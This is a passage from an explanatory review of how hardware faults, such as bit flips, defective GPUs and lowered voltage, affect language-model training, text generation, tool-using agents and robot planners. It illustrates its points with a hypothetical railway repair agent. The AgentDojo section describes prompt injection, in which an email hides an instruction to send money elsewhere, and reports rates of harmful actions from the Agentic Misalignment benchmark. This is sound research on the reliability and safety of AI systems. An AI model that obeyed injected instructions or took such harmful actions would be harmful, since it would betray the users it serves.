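*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SDCHunter, also developed at ByteDance. Unlike AEGIS, which runs all the time, SDCHunter starts when engineers notice something suspicious. Engineers often blame the software first. In one case, a GPU silently miscounted the tokens it had to distribute among parts of a model. The program crashed several lines later with a message about mismatched sizes, although the code at that point was correct.

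In another case, engineers restarted a job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in runs 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9, each time at a different step, but stayed normal in runs 3 and 4. A programming error would probably have caused a jump at the same step every time. The engineers stopped the job and eventually confirmed that a GPU was defective.

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 such GPUs and found that only a quarter of the silent faults had shown up in tests before deployment. Another quarter appeared within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after around a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more of them over time.

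The errors also depended on the input values and the number format. One GPU miscalculated only when its inputs fell within certain ranges, and then by less than 0.001. Four GPUs with faults in matrix multiplication worked correctly in the 16-bit formats used for much of the training arithmetic, but failed in 32-bit or 64-bit calculations. A stress test that didn't use the right inputs and format would have missed these faults. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts also looked normal.

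SDCHunter therefore repeats the real training steps with the original model and data. It splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same batch, and compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. When the fingerprints from one group of machines don't match, the operators remove the whole group and resume training from a checkpoint. SDCHunter then compares that group with a healthy one, layer by layer, until it finds the faulty GPU. Training resumes within an hour, and finding the faulty GPU takes less than another hour without delaying training.

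This works only if healthy machines produce results that are identical in every bit. Normally the results differ, because a computer rounds after each addition and the order of additions can vary. ByteDance fixes the order and the random choices throughout production training, which reduces speed by less than 0.01%. Without such a targeted search, tracing rare errors takes a great deal of computing. Zheng and colleagues estimate that, for a GPU that goes wrong in one step out of 10,000, an earlier replay method would use as much computing as training the model three times.

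SDCHunter has identified 40 defective GPUs in production, and in tests its overhead stayed below 4%. Zheng and colleagues report that it covered 100% of the confirmed cases, while the hardware diagnostic tools covered 30% and the best synthetic stress test covered 37.5%. All the percentages in this comparison correspond to whole numbers of GPUs out of 40, which suggests that the test set was the 40 GPUs SDCHunter had already found. If so, the 100% figure doesn't measure how many defective GPUs it misses. The trial with artificial faults is more informative. SDCHunter detected 91% of those faults, after three steps on average. Monitoring the loss detected 16%.

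The main weakness of replay is that someone must first notice a symptom. Fifteen of AEGIS's 18 incidents produced no training failure, so nobody would have had an obvious reason to start a replay.

### Deliberate faults in small models

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) created faults themselves, so they could choose where the faults occurred, which researchers who study real defects cannot do. They trained Llama-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU and flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. As in image classifiers, only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss.

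Faults in the forward pass mostly did little damage, but faults in the backward pass were much worse because they directly affected the gradient. Some faults raised the gradient's norm, a measure of its overall size, from its normal value of about 2 to 10¹⁹ or even infinity.

Many training programs limit such jumps by clipping. If the gradient norm exceeds a set limit, the program multiplies every gradient by the limit divided by the norm. Clipping prevented most of the severe damage, but when the norm was infinite, the multiplier became zero. The program then ignored the batch and continued in the direction of earlier steps. In a large run, this could waste one step of work by thousands of GPUs. Without clipping, one corrupted gradient permanently stopped the affected weights from training, because the optimizer divides each update by a running measure of past gradients, and that measure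 had become infinite.

The frequency of faults also mattered. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model had a loss of 4.30 without faults, 4.33 with a fault in every hundredth step and 4.77 with one in every tenth. With a fault in every thousandth step, the loss was the same as without faults, but a run of 1,000 steps contains only about one such fault, so this is weak evidence that faults at that rate are harmless.

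Altenbernd and colleagues then trained all three models for 10,000 steps, injecting a fault about every 100 steps in places where earlier tests had shown the most damage. They repeated the runs with a detector that checks for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and recomputes any step where it finds one.

| Model | Final loss without faults | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
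|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The damaged models ended with the loss that healthy ones had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault wasted about 30 to 40 steps. Recomputation removed the damage and took about 1% more time. But the researchers turned the fault off during each recomputation, whereas a GPU with a lasting defect, like those at ByteDance, might repeat the mistake.

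### Why the query and key path is vulnerable

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at where a fault strikes. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine which earlier tokens matter for the current one. The model computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can use. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

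Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If a fault in a key changes the third token's score from 0 to 40, that token gets practically 100%. The output is now wrong but normal in size, so a range check would probably miss it. If the fault instead changes the third token's value from 0.8 to 100,000, the output jumps to about 9,000, which is easy to notice.

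Xia and colleagues injected faults into two models with 124 million and 135 million weights. Faults in values caused large jumps in the loss that faded as training continued. Faults in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end. The researchers attribute this to the model learning from the wrong tokens, which alters its later updates. Altenbernd and colleagues thought faults in the forward pass had little lasting effect, but they compared their results with the spread between runs from different random starting points, about 0.006. Xia and colleagues used repeated runs from the same starting point as their baseline. Those runs differed by less than 0.0005, so the study could detect much smaller effects.

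The TrainSDC protection system computes queries and keys twice and monitors the size of other results in the forward pass. For the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ and divides the gradients by the same factor before the update. The scaling raises the gradients' exponents during the backward pass, so a flipped exponent bit is more likely to shrink a gradient than enlarge it. In tests on models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights, heavy faults made unprotected training diverge, while the full system kept the final loss within 0.001 of a fault-free run. It slowed training by 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on the other.

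Protecting queries and keys alone barely helped when faults could occur anywhere. With light faults, it reduced the larger model's excess loss only from 0.0172 to 0.0169, whereas the backward protection alone reduced it to 0.0003. So the query and key path is an especially weak point of the forward pass, but faults in the backward pass caused most of the damage in this test. When Xia and colleagues tested the detector from Altenbernd and colleagues, it slowed training by 11–12% and removed less than half of the excess loss from light faults, a much poorer result than its developers had reported.

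### What small models leave open

The largest model in these controlled studies has about one three-hundredth as many weights as Llama 3. The training was also short. After 10,000 steps, the 1.3-billion-weight model trained without faults was no better than the 350-million-weight one, which suggests that its training had hardly begun. Meta planned Llama 3's learning schedule for 1.2 million steps. Both teams also injected faults far more often than they occur in practice, so their losses can't be used to predict the damage in a real run.

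It is unclear whether experiments on small models overstate or understate the risk that defective processors pose to large training runs. A large run averages gradients from many more copies of the model, which dilutes a small error from any one of them. But it also has more GPUs that can fail and more time for damage to accumulate, and its training may be less stable. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, a study on real defective hardware, found that the effect of corruption depended strongly on the stability of training, and that NaN values appeared with larger models.

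### How much error training can absorb

Small hardware errors arguably act as noise in training. Each batch is a random sample of text, so gradients already vary from step to step, and later steps can correct a bad one. Zheng and colleagues tested this by changing 10% of the values in a model's calculations by 1% or 10%. At first the loss differed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

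However, Ma and colleagues found that on real defective machines, the weights could drift towards a different solution without a visible change in the loss. This drift may be harmless, because two healthy runs with different random choices also end with different weights. The higher final losses in the experiments by Altenbernd and Xia are better evidence of lasting damage. In a production job with about 10,000 GPUs, Lei and colleagues recorded sharp jumps in the loss and the gradient, which disappeared after they removed the faulty GPU and resumed training.

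The noise argument therefore seems sound for small, rare errors, but not for huge gradients or recurring faults. Ordinary training noise varies in direction and tends to average out, whereas a defective GPU may make similar errors whenever it processes similar numbers. The defects at ByteDance did recur, and they usually got worse. None of these studies compares a finished large model trained with a defective GPU to one trained without, so the harm to people who use such a model is still unknown.

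## The same memory fault in a text generator and in an agent

A bit flip in the memory of the machine that runs a model can corrupt one of its weights, even if the company trained the model on healthy chips. The railway might use one language model for both the report writer and the repair agent, so the same flip could happen in either. The flip can only change the text that the report writer produces, but the agent's harness may carry out instructions in the changed text.

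### How one wrong token spreads

A language model writes a report one token at a time. It first processes the whole prompt and stores each token's keys and values in a cache. Then it scores every token in its vocabulary and, in the simplest setting, adds the highest-scoring one to the text. It adds the new token's keys and values to the cache and scores the whole vocabulary again to choose the next token.

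Suppose the crack is at kilometre 41 and the report writer has written "crack at kilometre". Without a fault, "41" scores 9.0 and "14" scores 6.5. A flipped bit adds 3 to the score of "14", so the model writes "14" instead. Even if the hardware has no further faults, every later step treats "kilometre 14" as part of the text so far. The prompt still contains the right number, so the model might correct itself, but it may well recommend the access gate nearest to kilometre 14. If the flip had changed "the" to "a", the rest of the report would probably have stayed the same.

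A flip in a single calculation disturbs only one step, but a flip in a stored weight disturbs every step. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, traced examples of both through a model. The wrong weight corrupted one value for every token the layer was processing, and the next layer spread the error to those tokens' other values. The wrong calculation corrupted the values of only one token, and a normalisation layer then removed the error.

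Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults, mainly into models with seven or eight billion weights. In each run they flipped one or two bits of a calculated value, or two bits of a stored weight. Scores fell by an average of 2.28% relative to runs without faults. The largest fall was 13.09%, when the model Qwen2.5-7B solved school maths problems with a corrupted weight.

In the maths tests, corrupted weights distorted 13.28% of the outputs, filling them with repeated or meaningless tokens. Faults in calculations distorted about 1%. Whether flipped bits in a weight distort the output probably depends mostly on whether they include the highest exponent bit. Two random flips in a 16-bit weight hit that bit 12.5% of the time, which is close to the share of outputs distorted. Flips in the fraction bits alone distorted no outputs.

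In one example from Sun and colleagues, a plus sign has become a minus in an otherwise fluent solution. This kind of error is much harder to notice than distorted output such as a page of repeated tokens. They report that subtly wrong answers usually outnumbered distorted ones. However, they counted every wrong final answer as a failure, including those the model would have got wrong without the bit flips, so the flips caused fewer subtle errors than the count suggests.

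### Multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers

A language model answering a multiple-choice question behaves much like an image classifier. Sun and colleagues had the model score each option and took the highest-scoring one as its answer, so an error mattered only if it changed which option came first. Performance fell by 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and by 3.2% on open-ended ones. The largest average fall was 3.85%, on maths problems, because a wrong intermediate result carries through to the answer, whereas a translation can lose a word and still be usable.

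In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) studied the timing of faults. Their tool, LLMFI, can flip a bit while the model reads the prompt, produces the first token of the answer, or produces any later token. They tested three models with roughly four to nine billion weights on 13 sets of tasks, flipping one bit per run.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.5% when the fault affected the calculation of the first token. Later faults had no effect because the first token was already the answer. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 37.4% when a fault changed a weight at the first token. The models lost about 12% of their correct programs and only 5% of their correct yes-or-no answers, although the two falls are similar in percentage points.

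Faults at some tokens reduce accuracy far more than faults at others. Huang and colleagues took one maths problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token, from the fourth to the 64th. At most positions nearly all the answers stayed correct, but at two positions accuracy dropped by up to 10%. They suspect that the sensitive tokens are those the reasoning depends on, such as numbers used in a calculation, but they have no general way to identify them.

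A longer answer also gives the model more chances to recover. When Sun and colleagues let models reason step by step before answering, calculation faults during the reasoning barely changed the final answers. A corrupted weight lowered the score by about a tenth, a smaller drop than when the model had to answer immediately. So a text generator can repair some errors without tools or outside feedback.

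Generation is most sensitive to faults at the first token, so Huang and colleagues also propose producing that token twice and starting again if the two differ. In their tests with calculation faults, this check caught 82.2% of the harmful ones and delayed the first token by 3.37%. It would be less useful against a corrupted weight, which could produce the same wrong token both times.

### Random flips across a whole model

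An average loss of a few per cent can hide a small number of complete collapses. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) repeated a random-flip test 500 times on OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million weights stored as 8-bit integers. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of real text get worse. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

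The 5.2% comes from trials in which Liu and Chen flipped three bits in every 10,000, which in a model of this size means on the order of 200,000 flips per trial, so it does not measure the risk from a single flip. At the same rate, 0.1% to 3.4% of trials on four larger models collapsed. The highest share was for Qwen2.5-7B, which received nearly 16 million flips per trial, far more than ordinary memory faults would cause.

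Liu and Chen replayed the bit flips from representative collapses one by one and found single flips that could ruin the model on their own. The weights they traced all multiplied the same internal value in one layer. That value reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so an error in one of these weights did about 30 times as much damage as the same error elsewhere. So although eight-bit integers limit how wrong a weight can become, as they do in image classifiers, they can't guarantee that the result will be harmless. When Liu and Chen mathematically spread such large values over many weights, none of the four larger models collapsed in 1,000 trials each.

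### Two flipped bits in an agent's model

These experiments ended once the model had produced its text. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) let a harness act on the text. Before each faulty run, they picked one weight at random, flipped two of its bits and left it that way until the run ended. The tools and the harness worked normally, unlike in studies that put the fault in a tool. They recorded 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, using three models with 27 to 30 billion weights. More than 4,300 of the runs had a fault.

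The tasks came from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, a model must control the devices in a smart home. AgentDojo gives an agent tools and a task, and hides hostile instructions in the material it reads. Agentic Misalignment puts the agent in situations where it could choose a harmful action. Only AgentDojo lets the agent act, see the result and act again, so only its results can show the effect of that loop.

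Rubey and colleagues describe two visible errors on AgentDojo. In a token storm, the model repeats one token until it reaches the turn's output limit. In a malformed tool call, it names a tool or fills in its parameters in a way the harness can't accept. The table shows how common each error was in runs with a fault and how often the agent still completed the task.

| Model | Error | How common | Task still completed |
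|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Token storm | 11.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Malformed tool call | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Token storm | 1.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Malformed tool call | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | Token storm | 4.8% | 0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | Malformed tool call | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Agents recovered from malformed calls in two ways. Some detected that the requested change had not happened and sent a corrected call. Others compared the call with the tool's description and corrected the mismatch. If the repair agent sent the signalling computer a call to close "line 14, kilometre", it could use the rejection message to reorder the fields, whereas the report writer never receives such a reply.

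The zeros for token storms result partly from the harness's rules. A storm contains no valid action, so AgentDojo's harness treats it as a lack of progress and ends the run. A harness that discarded the storm and prompted the model again might save some of these runs, although the model would still be damaged. The experiment did not test this.

The 61.4% for Qwen3.8-27B needs more caution because Rubey and colleagues give no matching figure for runs without a fault. A model that often gets the call format wrong even without a fault would produce the same number. Two flipped bits in one of 27 billion weights seem unlikely to spoil most of a model's calls, given that the similar Qwen3.6-27B had trouble with only 11.0%.

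It is also unclear whether the 61.4% is a share of all runs with a fault, as in the table's caption, or of all tool calls, as in the main text. If it were a share of runs, at most 54.5% of the runs could have succeeded (the 38.6% without a malformed call, plus a quarter of the others). But Rubey and colleagues report that Qwen3.8-27B completed 57.0% of its AgentDojo tasks with a fault. The 61.4% must therefore refer to calls, unless the two results come from different sets of runs.

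That 57.0% is surprising because the same model completed only 51.0% of the tasks without a fault. The other two models lost 3.7 and 3.6 percentage points. Damaging a random weight is unlikely to improve an agent, so the six-point gain is probably ordinary variation, and the smaller losses could be too. A language model's output can vary from run to run even on sound hardware. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number of GPUs or the batch size can cause rounding differences in early tokens that make a reasoning model's later steps diverge. Huang and colleagues avoided this by making every step repeatable, so any changed answer had to come from the flip. Rubey and colleagues ran each task 8 to 13 times without a fault, and they leave a more rigorous statistical method for separating faults from normal variation to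 future work.

### Where the extra tokens come from

HomeBench has the most runs and gives the clearest result. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, while average output grew 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. A user who checked only accuracy would miss most of the change, which would appear as a higher computing bill.

Across all three benchmarks, faults increased output by 38.0%. Runs with token storms, in which the model repeated itself until something stopped it, account for 96.0% of the additional tokens, and no agent on AgentDojo recovered from a storm. The remaining runs added only about 1.5% to the total output. Rubey and colleagues attribute the increase to recovery, but their breakdown suggests that successful repair took few extra tokens.

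The increase on HomeBench can't come from repeated attempts either, because each HomeBench task has only one turn. On AgentDojo, where the agent could try again, output grew by 5.6%, but the number of turns fell by 5.1% because storms ended some runs early. A text generator can also suffer a storm, since Sun and colleagues found repeated tokens among the distortions. How much more output the fault wastes in an agent than in a text generator therefore depends heavily on the harness. A low output limit keeps a storm short, while a harness that keeps giving a failing agent new turns could allow many storms in a single task.

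### Changes in security and conduct

A fault could also make an agent easier to deceive. AgentDojo tests this with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email that tells it to send money elsewhere. Rubey and colleagues compared pairs of runs, one with a fault and one without, in which the agent completed its task both times. The attack success rate barely changed, going from 32.7% to 32.5% for Qwen3.6-27B, from 2.6% to 3.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 51.3% to 49.7% for Granite4.1-30B.

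The averages may hide a few dangerous flips. Rubey and colleagues chose one fault because it had already let an attack succeed, and ran the damaged Qwen3.6-27B on all the AgentDojo tasks. Attack success rose from 31.0% to 43.0% overall, and from 57.0% to 92.0% on tasks set in the messaging service Slack. The agent completed 58.0% of its errands, compared with 56.0% before the damage, so testing its ordinary work would not have revealed the fault. Because of how they chose the fault, the result shows that such a flip exists but not how common it is.

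On Agentic Misalignment, Qwen3.6-27B took a harmful action in 33.3% of runs without a fault and 42.2% of runs with one, but the rate fell for the other two models, from 5.6% to 3.4% and from 5.6% to 4.5%. All the fault-free rates are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that there were few fault-free runs, possibly only 18 per model. If so, one run changes the fault-free rate by 5.6 percentage points, and the rise for Qwen3.6-27B is equivalent to fewer than two runs. These figures give no reason to think that hardware faults generally make agents more likely to take harmful actions.

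### Would two flipped bits pass unseen?

Rubey and colleagues chose two bit flips because error-correcting code (ECC) memory repairs a single flip. Sun and colleagues did the same for stored weights, reasoning that ECC cannot correct a double flip. However, the common ECC design does detect double flips.

According to *GPUThor* (2026), NVIDIA's workstation GPUs store one byte of check bits for each 16-byte block of memory. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so both flips in one weight fall into the same block, and the memory would detect them the next time the program read the weight. The memory didn't detect them in the experiments because the researchers changed the weight through software, so the wrong number was stored with valid check bits.

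When the GPU detects an error it can't correct, error containment keeps the bad data from spreading and the driver terminates the affected application, according to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*. The NVIDIA manual that Rubey and colleagues cite for their fault model gives the same account. On such a GPU, most double flips would therefore stop the report writer or the repair agent with an error. The failure would be easy to notice, but it would cause problems if the agent had closed the line and not yet ordered the crew.

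Containment can fail, but the failures seem to be easy to notice. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that four of 848 NVIDIA Ampere GPUs in the Delta cluster had uncontained memory errors, and one of the four produced 99% of them. The errors came in bursts that could flood the logs, and they left the GPU unusable until someone reset it.

A wrong weight or product can still go unnoticed in other ways. Three or more flips in a block can defeat the check, so that the memory "corrects" the data to another wrong value. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* proposes codes that would cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with the common design. Chen, Tan and colleagues point out in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* that old or limited hardware often lacks error correction altogether, and the railway might well run its report writer on such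 a computer in a trackside cabinet.

On unprotected memory, though, a single flip should be much more common than two in the same weight, and it does less damage. When Huang and colleagues tested Phi, one of their models, its average accuracy over the 13 sets of tasks was 65.5% without a fault, 64.0% with one flip in a weight and 61.9% with two. The second flip more than doubled the loss in accuracy, although they call the difference between one flip and two slight.

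In a data centre, faulty arithmetic is a more worrying source of silent errors than faulty memory, because error-correcting memory can't catch it. The defective GPUs that ByteDance found during training made intermittent errors, so they behaved differently from a model with one damaged weight. The rates that Rubey and colleagues measured are therefore a poor guide to how often a real agent will fail. Their experiment is better evidence of what can happen once an undetected error reaches the model.

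### From a wrong token to a wrong action

The experiment's most serious outcome has the least data. In a few runs, the damaged model stayed fluent and issued a correctly formatted tool call with the wrong content. In one example from Rubey and colleagues, an agent updated a transaction without justification. In other cases, the agent misread a number or escalated a matter to the wrong place. They don't report how often this happened, or how often the same models made such mistakes without a memory fault.

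The feedback that helps an agent correct a malformed call gives little protection against this fault. If the repair agent sends an invalid location, the signalling computer rejects the call and the agent can try again. But if it asks to close the line at kilometre 14, which is a valid location but the wrong one, the computer closes the line there and confirms it. The confirmation then enters the agent's context as a fact, and the agent orders a crew for the same place. It could still discover the mistake by comparing the order with the original inspection data, but it would be using the damaged model to compare them.

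If the report writer produces the same wrong number, it has no effect until someone acts on the report. A track engineer who remembers where the camera car found the crack can correct the number before then. By the time she sees the agent's records, trains have already stopped at kilometre 14, while they are still running over the crack at kilometre 41.

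## Lowered voltage in a robot agent that plans and acts

Suppose the railway also owns a robot that walks along the track and tightens loose bolts. Unlike the repair agent, which works from a building with mains electricity, the robot runs on a battery. A language model, the planner, divides each job into subtasks such as "walk to kilometre 41" and "tighten the left bolt". A smaller model, the controller, uses the camera image to choose each movement. Both run on a chip inside the robot. The robot's designers can make the battery last longer by lowering the chip's voltage, but if they lower it too far, the chip makes arithmetic errors. The same error rate can ruin the planner's work but barely affect the controller's.

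### Why a lower voltage causes errors

Computing can take a large share of a robot's energy. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, cite a four-legged robot whose computers drew more than half of its power. Much of a chip's power goes into switching transistors on and off. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give this switching power as

activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

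Halving the clock frequency halves the power but doubles the time, so a calculation still takes the same switching energy. Lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.75 volts cuts the energy by about 31%, because switching energy scales with the square of the voltage and (0.75 / 0.9)² is about 0.69.

But transistors also switch more slowly at a lower voltage. The delay is proportional to

voltage / (voltage − threshold)^*a*

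where the threshold is the voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct and *a* is usually between 1 and 2. With a threshold of 0.3 volts and an *a* of 1.5, the same drop makes every circuit 28% slower. A calculation that took 1.7 nanoseconds now takes about 2.2. If the clock ticks every 2 nanoseconds, the chip stores the result before it is ready, and nothing reports an error.

*ActTune* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that slowing the clock to match the lower voltage makes calculations take longer, which can offset the energy savings and delay the robot's response to what it sees. This makes it tempting to lower the voltage without slowing the clock.

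The high-order bits are the most prone to errors because they settle last. A neural-network chip adds many products to a running total, which in these designs is 24 bits long. The usual format for signed whole numbers stores −1 as 24 ones. Adding 1 turns the lowest bit into 0 and carries a 1 to the next bit, which does the same, until all 24 bits are 0. If the clock ticks just before the last bit changes, the total is a 1 followed by 23 zeros, which stands for −8,388,608 instead of 0. Totals often cross zero because some products are positive and others negative.

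In *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026) simulated such errors in a chip design running at 0.5 volts. With identical transistors, almost all the errors fell in the top seven of the 24 bits. Real transistors vary slightly, and in a bad but realistic case the errors began as low as the 12th bit. One slow arithmetic unit was enough to reduce the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to 0%.

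A real graphics processor behaved quite differently. Omidi and colleagues lowered the voltage of an NVIDIA RTX 3090 from 1.03 to about 0.8 volts at the same clock frequency. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the fraction bits of floating-point numbers, where they do little harm, and a trained classifier lost little accuracy. But the researchers chose the lowest voltage at which the machine still ran stably, which probably excluded the settings with larger errors.

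### The same errors in a planner and a controller

Xie and colleagues tested JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. Its planner is a language model with 7.9 billion weights. Its controller has 61 million weights, and the researchers class it as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. To obtain a stone pickaxe, for example, the planner lists subtasks such as mining logs, and the controller carries out each one over hundreds of steps. If a subtask is unfinished after 600 steps, the agent calls the planner again. A task still unfinished after 12,000 steps counts as a failure.

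Both models used 8-bit weights and inputs. The researchers flipped random bits in the results of matrix multiplications, first in the planner and then in the controller, and repeated each trial at least 100 times. The agent's success rate collapsed at a bit error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the planner, but did not drop noticeably until the rate in the controller reached about 1 × 10⁻⁴, which is 5,000 times higher. Both thresholds are approximate, and Xie and colleagues say in their introduction that both models work well at rates up to about 10⁻⁷, five times the planner's threshold.

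The controller tolerates a higher error rate than the planner, and the amount of arithmetic per call can't explain the difference. One planner call takes 5.3 trillion multiply-adds (multiplications whose products are added to a running total), and one controller call takes 102 billion. But a job needs far more controller calls than planner calls, and a thousand controller calls take 102 trillion multiply-adds, about 19 times as many as one planner call.

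By a rough estimate, one planner call produces around a billion totals of 24 bits each, since a typical total in a language model of this size adds up about 5,000 products. An error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would flip about 500 of those bits. At the controller's threshold, a single step would contain tens or hundreds of thousands of flipped bits.

### Why the planner is more sensitive

An error in the plan lasts longer than an error in a single movement. If an error changes "walk to kilometre 41" to "walk to kilometre 14", the railway's robot can make every movement correctly and still arrive at the wrong place. If the error instead makes the controller step left, the next camera image shows the robot off course, and the next step can correct it. A changed movement may also do no harm, because several movements may be equally good. In JARVIS-1, the controller can spend 600 steps on a bad subtask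 before the agent requests a new plan, which takes 20 seconds at the 30 steps per second the agent needs.

The planner's arithmetic is also more fragile. Like other large language models, it produces a few internal values that are much larger than the rest. A common form of normalisation then divides each value by the root mean square of its group, so one wrong value can distort all the others. The values 3, −3, 3 and −3 have a root mean square of 3, so they become 1, −1, 1 and −1. If an error turns the first 3 into 300, the root mean square rises to about 150, and the other three values shrink to 0.02 or −0.02. Normalisation can also remove an error, as it did in an example from Sun and colleagues.

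To test this explanation, Xie and colleagues injected errors into individual parts of each model. In the planner, the parts directly before a normalisation layer were clearly more sensitive to errors than the part that computes the attention keys. In the controller, whose internal values are more even, the parts hardly differed in sensitivity. *ReaLM* (2025), an earlier study with some of the same researchers, had also identified normalisation as a weak point in language models.

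The numerical example in *CREATE* is less convincing because it compares changes in a mean and a standard deviation, which are not directly comparable. An error raised the mean of a group of values in the planner from 5.36 to 9.93, but raised the standard deviation of a group in the controller only from 7.05 to 7.21.

### Clamping, rotation and variable voltage

Xie and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is a range check like those for image classifiers. A small circuit at the output of the arithmetic units replaces any out-of-range total with zero and adds about 0.1% to the chip's area and power. At an error rate of 10⁻⁵ in the planner, the check raised the success rate on the wooden pickaxe task from 0% to 85%.

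The planner's few huge values make the normal range wide, so harmful errors can still fall within it. The researchers therefore rotate the weights, which means multiplying them by a fixed matrix that spreads large values over many positions. With four positions, the values (8, 0, 0, 0) become (4, 4, 4, 4), which have the same root mean square. The largest value is now 4 instead of 8, so the clamping circuit can use a tighter limit. The researchers also build the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights, which keeps the model's output the same. They do all this before the robot starts work, so it adds no time later. Liu and Chen used a similar idea to protect language models against flipped bits in their weights.

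With both remedies, the planner still achieved 85.6% success on the stone pickaxe at an error rate of 10⁻², compared with about 90% at low error rates. At that rate, about one total in five contains a flipped bit if all 24 bits are equally exposed. Xie and colleagues attribute the controller's greater resilience mainly to how often the agent calls it, but this result suggests that the arithmetic matters more. The protected planner ran just as rarely as before but tolerated an error rate about 500,000 times higher. A plan's long life probably determines how much damage a wrong plan does, while the large values and normalisation determine how easily the planner produces one.

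The third remedy applies to the controller, which can tolerate more errors at some moments than at others. An error while JARVIS-1 is looking for a tree may only make it wander, but an error while it is chopping can ruin the attempt, because it has to hit the same block repeatedly. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern in other robot models, though with rounding errors rather than hardware faults. They briefly reduced the numerical precision of models that control a simulated robot arm. Success fell from 95% to about 43–45% for one class of movements but stayed at 92.5–95% for another.

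To recognise critical steps, Xie and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how evenly the controller divides its preference among the possible actions:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each action. Four equally likely actions give an entropy of 1.39 (with natural logarithms). If one action has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Low entropy suggests that a particular action matters, so the chip raises the voltage when entropy is low and can lower it when entropy is high.

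A small separate network predicts the entropy from the camera image and the subtask. This network always runs at full voltage so that it doesn't make errors itself. The chip adjusts the controller's voltage every five steps. Success rates fell when it did so only every 10 or 20 steps.

Entropy measures indecision, so a rule based on it can miss danger. The track robot might be unsure which way to move because a person has stepped in front of it, and the rule would then lower the voltage when a mistake could injure that person. This weakness does little harm in Minecraft, but a real robot would need a separate rule for people and other hazards.

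### How much longer the battery lasts

At 0.75 volts without protection, JARVIS-1 almost never succeeded. Clamping alone brought its success rate back to an average of 71% of normal across eight tasks, and adding rotation brought it to 97%. Running at low voltage without protection can waste energy because the agent takes more steps and may still fail.

Xie and colleagues report that combining all three remedies with the lowest voltage that preserved success on each task saved an average of 40.6% of the computing energy. The saving for the whole chip was smaller, about 30 to 37%, because the chip also uses energy to move data to and from memory.

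They estimate that batteries would last 15 to 30% longer, assuming computing uses at least about as much energy as the motors. If computing accounts for a share *s* of the robot's energy and the chip saves a fraction *r* of that share, the battery lasts 1 / (1 − *sr*) times as long. A robot that spends half its energy on computing and saves 35% of that would run 21% longer. If computing took a tenth of the energy, the gain would be about 4%.

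The researchers simulated a detailed chip design, used a computer game as the world, and injected the errors with software. They used no physical robot or battery. With 100 trials, a success rate near 90% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a collapse, but "no loss of success" could still mean a small loss. When the researchers kept repeating one test, the measured rate was 85% after 20 trials, 92.5% after 80 and 89.5% after 200.

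The randomness of the errors may matter more. Maras and colleagues argue that in a regular grid of arithmetic units, a slow circuit will fail persistently because it always does the same kind of work. If the same unit fails at every step, the robot could keep drifting left, and the next camera image would not help much.

Using fewer bits per number also saves energy and is less risky. *GAVINA* (2025) argues that it offers a much better trade-off between energy and accuracy than lowering the voltage has so far. The two methods can work together. When Xie and colleagues reduced their protected planner from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, its success rate under injected errors stayed about the same.

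### Other robot models

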